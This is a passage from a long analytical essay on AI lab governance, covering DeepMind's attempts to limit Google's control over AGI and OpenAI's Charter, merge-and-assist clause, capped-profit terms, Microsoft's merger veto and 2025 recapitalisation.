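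Intelligence officials were better placed than almost anyone to investigate, and even they could only report that they had found nothing. A member of Congress or a research agency official would have had to take Altman's word or ignore him. Ignoring him was also risky, because if China had been building AGI, a laboratory recruiting from the same small group of researchers might well have heard about it first.

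The claim pressured the US government by making it seem dangerous not to pay, much as Clark said the countries plan would pressure every government. No released record shows that Altman's meetings were part of that plan, and he would have had the same reason to exaggerate without it. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the plan as a matter of national security in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare.

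An honest developer could mislead officials too. In his email of 12 July, Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of August. Neither prediction came true. He was writing to colleagues and had no obvious reason to deceive them, though he asked for more money in the same message. Officials who heard these forecasts from him would have had good reason to think him sincere, but planning around them would have been a mistake.

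Governments can reduce the problem by separating the office that funds AI from the one that receives information about it, and by asking for evidence before they discuss money. They also need some expertise of their own. Besides the measuring agency he proposed in 2018, Clark asked Congress for more doctoral fellowships and government-run competitions. None of this money would have gone directly to OpenAI, and the agency could have used its own measurements to check what OpenAI's representatives told it.

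## What DeepMind negotiated with Google over control of AGI

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders were still looking for the money to build AGI, but DeepMind's founders had already sold their company to Google in 2014. The founders spent about seven years trying to keep Google from having sole control of what they built. They negotiated almost entirely in private, and no lawsuit has made their correspondence public, as Musk's did with OpenAI's.

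### The conditions of the sale

Demis Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when the largest technology companies began bidding for researchers, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto auctioned themselves in 2012, and Google won with an offer of $44 million. DeepMind entered the auction but quickly dropped out.

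The founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Google agreed and paid about $650 million. Facebook offered the founders more but would not accept the conditions.

Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, confirmed part of this in 2023, when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they had made an "ethics and safety board" a condition of the acquisition. He helped run the company and spoke under his own name, so the promise of a board is well established, though the board's powers are not.

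It is also unclear how much the conditions influenced the sale. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis went to see Mark Zuckerberg mainly to make Google hurry. Hassabis tested Zuckerberg by bringing up other technologies, found him as excited about 3D printing as about AI, and decided that he was bluffing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk had no serious computing power.

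Hassabis may have had all these reasons. But if he sold DeepMind largely to get access to Google's computers, he was in a poor position to enforce the conditions afterwards, because he would lose that access if he left.

### The review agreement

In March 2019, Hal Hodson published *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* in The Economist's magazine *1843*. He reported that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind made.

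Neither company has published the agreement. Hodson's unnamed sources disclosed its name and effect, and some of them had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Futurism. In Futurism's summary, Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board. Those who signed non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate reason to stay anonymous, but outsiders cannot check the sources' understanding of the contract against its wording.

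How much the agreement limited Google would depend on its wording. It reportedly covered AGI, so somebody had to decide when a system counted as AGI, and until then Google could presumably use DeepMind's work as it liked. The "control" that Hodson's sources described may have been a veto over releases, ownership of the software, or only a right to review Google's plans.

A contract between a company and its owner is also hard to enforce. Google owned all of DeepMind, and an owner can usually appoint new directors, who could then agree to change the contract or decline to sue over it. The agreement would have been much stronger if someone Google could not dismiss, such as an outside board member, had the right to sue Google over it. No public information shows whether anyone had that right.

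### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk met Hassabis through the investor Peter Thiel's circle and invited him to SpaceX, his rocket company, where Hassabis suggested that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity. *The control key* (2023), published in TIME, reports that Musk fell silent for almost a minute and then invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to monitor the company. A few weeks later he described DeepMind to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page later saw DeepMind's software playing Atari video games and wanted to buy the company. When Google bought it, Musk made a profit but lost his stake.

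The ethics board gave Musk another chance to follow DeepMind's progress. It first met on 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, write that the board's job was to ensure that DeepMind's technology did no harm now that Google owned it. Musk, Page and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. About a month earlier, Musk and Page had argued bitterly at Musk's birthday party over whether AI would destroy humanity.

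Four months later OpenAI announced its founding, with Musk as co-chair and Hoffman among the donors. The two men had come as guests, and according to Mallaby they used what they learned there against Hassabis. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum essay about Mallaby's book, quotes his description of Hassabis's anger.

OpenAI's emails show that on 24 June, seven weeks before the meeting, Musk agreed to Altman's detailed plan for a new laboratory. He was therefore already planning a competitor when he attended the meeting to oversee DeepMind. He may have left more determined or with a better idea of whom to recruit, but he did not get the idea for the laboratory there. No public source identifies a particular fact that he learned at the meeting and used.

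Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind's leaders tried hard to stop Ilya Sutskever from leaving Google for OpenAI and were "a little perturbed" when he went. But they still thought they were far ahead, and did not really worry until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

DeepMind did not repeat the meeting, because doing so would have meant describing its plans to a co-chair and a donor of OpenAI, a rival laboratory. OpenAI's launch also ended Hassabis's hope of reducing the danger of AI by gathering the best developers into one team, as the Manhattan Project had done with physicists.

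A board like this needs members who can judge a plan for AGI, but those people are often the ones best able to copy it, or to pay someone else to. Suleyman saw this problem with academics, whom many people have suggested as auditors of AI companies, because doctoral students who examine a laboratory's models may take a job at a competitor a year or two later. He preferred consultants like those companies hire to test their computer security, who lose business if they leak. He also recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord had visited DeepMind almost every week for years. Ord was not a competitive threat, but he was not an engineer either, and Suleyman did not consider the visits a practical way to oversee the company.

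DeepMind could have required members to declare any plans for a rival and leave the room, or it could have told them what its systems did without discussing what it planned to build next. The second precaution matches Altman's distinction between capabilities and methods. It would have protected DeepMind only partly, because a demonstration of the Atari program had been enough for Page to decide that he wanted the company.

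### Project Mario

After the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind's leaders looked for a way to get the company partly or wholly out of Google. Mallaby, in a 2026 account in Colossus magazine, calls this effort Project Mario. It included a new board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company Google set up in 2015) and three independents.

If each company's three members voted together and a decision needed five votes, the companies could use their six votes to pass anything they agreed on. If they disagreed, the side that persuaded two of the three independents would win, so the independents would decide. Of the eight ways the independents could vote, four would favour DeepMind and four would favour Alphabet.

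The outcome depends largely on how many votes a decision needs. The table shows what happens when DeepMind makes a proposal, all three Alphabet members oppose it, and nobody abstains.

| Votes needed to pass | Independents DeepMind needs to win | Independents Alphabet needs to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 of 9 | Cannot win | 0 |

A higher voting threshold helps the side that doesn't need the board to act. If Alphabet had needed the board's permission to use an AGI, a seven-vote requirement would have let DeepMind's three members block it on their own. But if Alphabet could have gone ahead unless seven members voted to stop it, the board would have been almost useless to DeepMind.

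Each company's members might not have voted together, either. If one DeepMind member had sided with Alphabet, Alphabet would have had four votes and needed only one independent, while DeepMind would have needed all three. Alphabet paid the salaries of everyone at DeepMind, so a DeepMind member was more likely to defect than an Alphabet member. The choice of independents mattered even more. If Alphabet could have appointed two of them, it could have chosen people who shared its views and won every vote.

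Even a fair board could not have made Alphabet keep paying for the computers unless a contract required it, although the board could have told Alphabet not to use an AGI. The independent members would also have known only what the two companies told them, and both companies might have wanted to launch the same risky product.

Still, DeepMind's leaders sought less control than Musk did in September 2017, when he proposed an arrangement to OpenAI's other founders that would have initially given him four of seven votes. DeepMind's leaders asked for only a third of the seats, apparently because they cared more about denying Google a majority than about having one themselves.

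### The meeting with Pichai and the plan to leave

The talks included a meeting in January 2017 with Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive when Page moved up to run Alphabet. *Book review* describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around that time. In Mallaby's portrait, Pichai seemed to the reviewer "a bit myopic" about what AI could become, while Google's two founders understood it better but were no longer active enough to make up for this. DeepMind had made its deal with Google under Page and now had to defend it to Pichai, who was responsible for Google's current products. Pichai also took over Alphabet in December 2019.

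Mallaby also reports a $1 billion plan for leaving Google. DeepMind lost £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019, and at that rate $1 billion would have lasted roughly eighteen months. Mallaby put Google's spending on DeepMind's research at nearly $1 billion a year, which would have used up the money in little more than a year.

Google owned DeepMind's software and patents, so the people who left would also have had to start again with only what they knew. Their main leverage was that many of the world's leading AI researchers worked at DeepMind and might have left with them, which would have left Google with the company it had bought but without many of its best researchers. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that threats to leave become less effective as a company gets close to AGI. If Brockman and Sutskever were right, DeepMind's founders were in a stronger position that year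 than they would ever be again.

DeepMind might have managed to raise more money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and far more later, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised billions from Amazon and Google. *Book review* infers from these examples that an independent laboratory could have found enough money, though with difficulty. But both laboratories got much of their money from large technology companies, so DeepMind might have ended up depending on another such company instead of Google.

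### The global interest company

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours about another version of the idea, in which DeepMind would have become a "global interest company". It would have had a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected, and a charter that set out an ethics and safety mission for AGI. It would have been able to spend much of its income on scientific and social projects.

The new DeepMind was to be a company limited by guarantee, a legal form that many British charities use. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a fixed sum, often £1, if it fails, and they receive no dividends. Google therefore could not have owned shares in the new DeepMind, and would have needed a contract to secure any return on its money. The directors would have had a duty to consider everyone's interests, but could still have decided against them.

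According to Suleyman, Alphabet got "cold feet" in 2019 after a different experiment in outside oversight went wrong. Google had set up an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss questions such as whether Google should help improve military drones. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* lists eight members, while Suleyman remembered nine. The members had no legal power to block anything and would have seen only what Google chose to show them.

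One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google employees and others objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people, several members left, and Google closed the council after about a week. Suleyman blamed "cancel culture" and called the outcome a travesty, because he had spent two years on the project. The critics could fairly have answered that a council with no formal powers depends entirely on its members' reputations. Suleyman said Alphabet's leaders concluded that the same thing would happen to the global interest company.

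Alphabet's reaction makes some sense, since a board with real power over AGI would have caused much angrier arguments about its membership. But the council's collapse does not fully explain why the talks failed, because they continued for another two years. Suleyman was less close to the last part of the talks because he left DeepMind for a policy job at Google in 2019.

DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Parmy Olson broke the news in The Wall Street Journal the next month, citing people familiar with the matter, as Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* noted. Her sources said the founders had suggested a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had spent on DeepMind.

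Olson also reported that a board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's work. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge, identifies the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Seven years earlier, in 2014, the founders had asked for independent technologists and ethicists. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

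### Google's case

Google had good reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind outright and covered its losses every year, and its executives had said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI. Few boards would pay for a laboratory and then give up the right to profit from its most valuable invention. DeepMind also relied on Google's computers, and $1 billion would not have been enough for the founders to replace them.

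Google could also argue that its ownership was good for safety, because a laboratory with a rich owner does not have to impress investors every year or sell a product before it is ready. OpenAI had no such owner and soon had to raise money from Microsoft. An independent DeepMind would also have had to raise money while competing with other laboratories.

Later events gave some further support to Google's position. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in April 2023, after ChatGPT had overtaken both. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, called the merger Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the two teams disliked each other and worked eight time zones apart, but that together they had overtaken OpenAI within two and a half years. Google could not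 easily have merged them if half of the researchers had belonged to a separate charity. But the lead had gone by August 2026, when Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* described the company as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

These arguments, mostly about money, products and speed, explain why Google would not give up DeepMind's profits or researchers, but not why it needed sole control of an AGI. Google could have kept every ordinary product and still given outsiders a veto over one narrow class of system. Perhaps the two companies discussed such a deal and could not define the class, or perhaps Google feared that AGI would be the product that finally repaid its investment.

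Some of Google's scientists came to feel limited by its duty to shareholders. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. Google invested in the new company. Axios quoted Dean as saying that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its own financial interest.

### What outsiders could learn at the time

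When the sale became public in January 2014, outsiders knew little except that DeepMind had asked for an ethics board. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what could worry DeepMind enough to insist on one. They wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity. Google had just bought seven robotics companies, one of which had military contracts, and with no facts available, people could imagine a robot army. Later that year, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* could report only that Hassabis was still working on the board.

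The Guardian's questions about the board's members and work went unanswered. Hassabis called it "an internal board" in January 2016, five months after the meeting at SpaceX, although Musk and Hoffman were from outside Google. He may have meant that the board reported inside the company, or that the outsiders had left by then. Either way, readers could not have guessed that it had met at the offices of Musk, who now co-chaired OpenAI, DeepMind's newest competitor. In April 2019, The Verge reported that DeepMind had still never revealed the board's members or activities.

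Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing the plans that DeepMind showed its board would have given every competitor the information Hassabis thought Musk and Hoffman had taken. But the company could have published the board's membership and powers without revealing anything about its research. Someone might then have asked in public why a man helping to set up a rival laboratory had a seat on the board.

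Starting in 2016, DeepMind accepted outside reviewers for its health business, which worked with Britain's National Health Service. Google then moved that business into its own health division with little notice to DeepMind or the hospitals, according to Futurism. In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that Google was dissolving the review panel, the same month it gave up its advisory council. The reviewers knew more about DeepMind than most outsiders did, but they had no say in whether the panel would continue.

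### Hodson's account and Mallaby's

Hodson, writing while DeepMind's talks with Google were still going on, reported that the founders had protected themselves well with a contract that put AGI under the control of a board they dominated. Mallaby, writing after the talks had failed, reported that the board met at SpaceX but soon failed, and that the founders then spent years asking Google for a new board.

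If the founders already controlled the board that would control AGI, it is hard to see why they would ask for three of the nine seats on another. Hodson's sources may have overstated the contract, perhaps because they admired Hassabis or wanted colleagues to believe the company was safe from Google. Or the contract may have said what they claimed but been of little use, if it applied only after DeepMind had built AGI and Google could decide everything before that. In that case, the founders would have had good reason to seek a structure that took effect at once.

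Suleyman's interview fits the second explanation slightly better. He called the ethics and safety board a first step and the global interest company the next attempt, and said "in a way DeepMind was never independent". He did not mention a contract giving the board control of AGI, but he had no particular need to, because the question was about outside participation.

Neither account can replace the text of the contract, but Mallaby had better access than Hodson. He interviewed Hassabis at length and spoke to about a hundred other people inside and outside DeepMind. Hassabis disliked the chapter on his attempts to leave Google, so Mallaby evidently did not write it to please him. But Mallaby's sources were recalling negotiations from up to ten years earlier, and they knew that the founders had lost. Hodson's sources did not yet know the outcome, so their confidence in the agreement is useful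 evidence of what some people close to DeepMind believed in 2019.

### Influence from within

Hassabis came to believe that he could do more for safety through his own influence inside Google than through a formal governance structure. His experience partly supports this. The ethics board had helped to inform a competitor and the advisory council had lasted a week, while Hassabis became head of all of Google's main AI research after the 2023 merger.

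With only personal influence, Hassabis could persuade Pichai but not overrule him, and outsiders could not tell when he had tried and failed. He also could not pass that influence on to a successor, whereas he could have passed on a seat on a board with a veto.

In July 2026 Hassabis again asked for outside control, this time over every leading laboratory, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Laboratories would take part voluntarily at first, but eventually a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted independent members to hold a majority of its board seats, whereas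 Project Mario would have given them a third.

The board would also have representatives from industry. If they could see test results for a competitor's unreleased model, they would be in much the same position as Musk and Hoffman at SpaceX. The body could avoid this by letting only its own staff see the results, and Hassabis wanted it to have enough money to hire first-rate experts.

Three weeks after publishing the proposal, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told colleagues that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the laboratory, reports to Pichai.

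## What OpenAI promised in its Charter and its investor terms

OpenAI announced limits on itself, whereas DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating privately to limit Google's power over AGI. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a few months after its founders had fallen out over control, and in 2019 it made investors sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns.

OpenAI was working on its Charter and its investor terms at the same time. On 23 April 2018, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Shivon Zilis told Musk that OpenAI wanted to raise money by selling "equity that has a fixed maximum return" instead of a new digital currency. She added that its software was improving so quickly at Dota that some staff worried AGI might come sooner than they had thought.

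### The Charter clause by clause

OpenAI's mission in the Charter is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI planned to try to build AGI itself, but it would also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", so it could fulfill its mission even if another developer built AGI first.

In the first of the Charter's four principles, on distributing benefits, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It did not explain how much concentration would be undue. It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests first, and the beneficiaries can usually sue one who doesn't. But members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting humanity, so they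 depend on state attorneys general, who supervise charities, to enforce that duty.

The second principle, on long-term safety, contains the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. In the third, OpenAI says that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. These principles are in tension, because a laboratory at the cutting edge adds to the competition that worried OpenAI, and the clause does not require OpenAI to stop competing while it is ahead.

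The last principle is about cooperation. In 2018, OpenAI was publishing most of its research. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, and expected sharing its work on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI first acted on this forecast ten months later, with GPT-2. It did not promise to tell a government, a rival or the public what its unpublished systems could do.

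Altman had sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The draft already contained the merge-and-assist clause, in almost the same words as the final version. OpenAI later changed "assiduously" to "diligently", which makes little difference, but it also removed "creative" from its definition of AGI. The draft's definition had set a lower bar, so the change probably delays when OpenAI would have to keep its promises about AGI. The emails do not show who removed the word or why.

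### When OpenAI would have to step aside

The merge-and-assist clause is meant to stop a race in the last stages of developing advanced AI. If OpenAI dropped out, the leading project would have one fewer competitor pressing it to hurry, and could use OpenAI's researchers and computers to make its system safer. Other competitors could keep racing, since the promise binds only OpenAI.

OpenAI limited the promise to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" but named nobody to judge whether a rival qualified. Mission statements don't help much, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to work for the benefit of humanity (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). OpenAI could judge a rival by its conduct instead, but then its own leaders would be deciding whether a competitor deserved to win. The limit is sensible, because helping a reckless project could be worse than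 racing it, but it also gives OpenAI an easy excuse to keep competing.

OpenAI would also have to find out that a rival was close, although the rival might not have released its best system. Laboratories could test each other's models to find out. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies tried to arrange this. They got as far as contracts before the deal fell through, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Even with a deal, each company could have held back its strongest model.

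The typical trigger that OpenAI suggested, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, requires a forecast about a particular project, not just the whole field. If three laboratories had 25%, 20% and 15% chances of being the first to build AGI within two years, there would be a 60% chance that at least one of them built it, but none would have a better-than-even chance of being first. "Success" could also mean building AGI at all, even after another laboratory. If the three use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together, each might have a 55% chance of building it in time, and all three would meet the condition. OpenAI did not say which meaning it intended, or which project it would help if several qualified.

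According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The table uses this forecast to show how the clause would apply to a leading rival, such as Google DeepMind or Anthropic, in late 2026.

| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is close to AGI | Hassabis told colleagues at Google DeepMind that AGI felt "close at hand" | Possibly met |
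| It has a better-than-even chance within two years | If OpenAI needs only months, a rival with similar models may well need less than two years | Plausible, but depends on the definition of AGI |
| It would get there before OpenAI | Altman expects OpenAI to have AGI within months | Unmet, if he is right |
| It is value-aligned and safety-conscious | OpenAI has published no test | Undefined |
| The two companies have agreed on specifics | In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking how OpenAI would carry out the promise | Unmet, as far as outsiders know |

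Anyone who shares Altman's confidence that OpenAI will build AGI first can conclude from the third condition that the company never has to stop competing. But he could be wrong. If a rival builds AGI in late 2027, and a careful forecaster could have predicted this, OpenAI should already have been negotiating with that rival in 2026. Altman may also have been using a looser definition of AGI than the Charter's.

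### The capped profit

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The table shows who would have received the money at different levels of success.

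| What the stake would earn without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

Until an investment had grown a hundredfold, an investor had the same financial incentives as a shareholder in any other company. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI made OpenAI's owners extraordinarily rich. In a later essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that the cap also served safety, because without one the company might try to capture value "without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

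The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if OpenAI's investors got nothing. In 2022 Altman told Musk that the structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

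Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. The board had eight members at the launch, so at most three could have had stakes. If three did, the other five would have made those decisions, and three votes would have been sufficient if only a simple majority was required.

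These rules are strong as written, but someone had to decide when a conflict existed. They also covered only stakes in OpenAI's own company, so a director could own part of an OpenAI supplier and still vote. This later became a problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company from 2026, lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares.

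One director, Holden Karnofsky, reportedly opposed the new structure because he thought it badly undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show that he voted against it, according to the New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz, which Zvi quotes. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation, and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, but his objection was reasonable, since the nonprofit was giving investors the first claim on a very large amount of money.

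In the last few days before publishing the announcement, OpenAI added a sentence reserving the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The draft Altman sent Musk on 6 March did not contain it. The published version committed OpenAI "legally and personally" to its mission, but not to the capped-profit structure. OpenAI also deleted a remark that it was open to earning money from licensing in the meantime.

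### Microsoft's power to block a merger

Four months later OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei, who was still at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal, with preserving the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and that Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

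In Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the reporters that he doesn't remember this.

Amodei now runs Anthropic and has a reason to make Altman look dishonest. But he is unlikely to have invented the contract clause, because OpenAI or Microsoft could disprove it by publishing the contract. Altman's answer also leaves open whether the clause existed. The argument between the two men is harder to check.

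Under a Microsoft veto over mergers, OpenAI could still have kept part of its Charter promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. It could have halted its own training and lent researchers to the rival. But it would have needed Microsoft's permission to merge, which was the fullest kind of help and the one it had advertised to investors that March. Microsoft had just paid $1 billion for access to OpenAI's technology and had little reason to let a competitor absorb it. The agreements that put the Charter first might have overridden the veto, depending on wording that neither company has released.

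OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally gave Microsoft no rights to AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how this limit changed. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In April 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI limit had ended. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive.

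### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025 and abolished the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. That valued the whole company at $500 billion. At that price, the earliest investors would have reached their cap of a hundred times their investment if they had bought in when the company was worth $5 billion or less and their share had not shrunk as others joined.

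The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain objected that this gives the foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, and could not judge whether the foundation had made a good bargain because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the old caps.

To illustrate what was at stake, suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure) before the nonprofit received anything. The table leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's small direct stake in the old company, and its figures are based on the foundation keeping its full 26%.

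| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under the new terms, the foundation does better if OpenAI becomes merely one of the world's largest companies, but much worse if AGI makes it larger than any company in history. OpenAI created the cap for that outcome. In return, the foundation has money to spend now, and its stake had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026.

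The foundation's powers over the company do not depend on that 26%. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it holds Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Any change to the company's mission or sale of its material assets requires the foundation's approval. The foundation's safety committee has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can stop a release even when the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

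### Is it still nonprofit control?

Board chair Bret Taylor said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control OpenAI, as quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that its critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

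The foundation's power to appoint every director is the best argument on OpenAI's side. There is also some evidence that the foundation uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had held up others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* argued that with a 26% stake, the nonprofit foundation had given up nearly three-quarters of its control. This confuses ownership with votes, because the Class N shares would let the foundation appoint the board even if it owned much less. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every shareholder votes and the foundation opposes a removal, passing it takes about 90% of the shares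 the foundation doesn't own. Microsoft, with 27% of the company, could block the removal by siding with the foundation.

A better objection is that nearly the same people run the foundation and the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two foundation directors to stay off the company's board within a year. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second such director alongside Kolter. The foundation's other nine directors sit on both boards. They must put the mission first when they act for the foundation, but weigh it against shareholders' interests when they act for the company, except on safety and security. The foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors is a much weaker check when these nine people are supervising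 themselves.

The foundation also lost the old nonprofit's powers to manage the business and, except on safety and security issues, to insist that the mission come before profit. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The foundation does not have that right, although its safety committee could still block an AGI it considered dangerous. The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff.

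The old structure did not guarantee nonprofit control either. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Microsoft and OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated after the nonprofit's board dismissed him in 2023. The board had full legal control at the time but could not enforce its decision. The new arrangement is best described as a nonprofit veto on safety matters and a power of appointment that could become real control if more of the directors were independent of the company.

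The foundation could also give this power away. The memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to surrender the Class N shares, and requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the board consents to weakening their rights. Investors may press for this when OpenAI goes public. OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing because of safety concerns, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), but it may list in 2027.

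### Whether the merge-and-assist clause still binds OpenAI

In the October 2025 memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had recommitted to stopping and assisting. But it also noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. California could perhaps argue in court that the company would break the agreement by ignoring its published principles, but the case would be difficult because OpenAI agreed only to publish the promise, and the promise was vague.

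On 26 April 2026, Altman then published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which left out the merge-and-assist clause without withdrawing it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes further than the document does. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean a joint pause, but it does not require OpenAI to let anyone else finish first.

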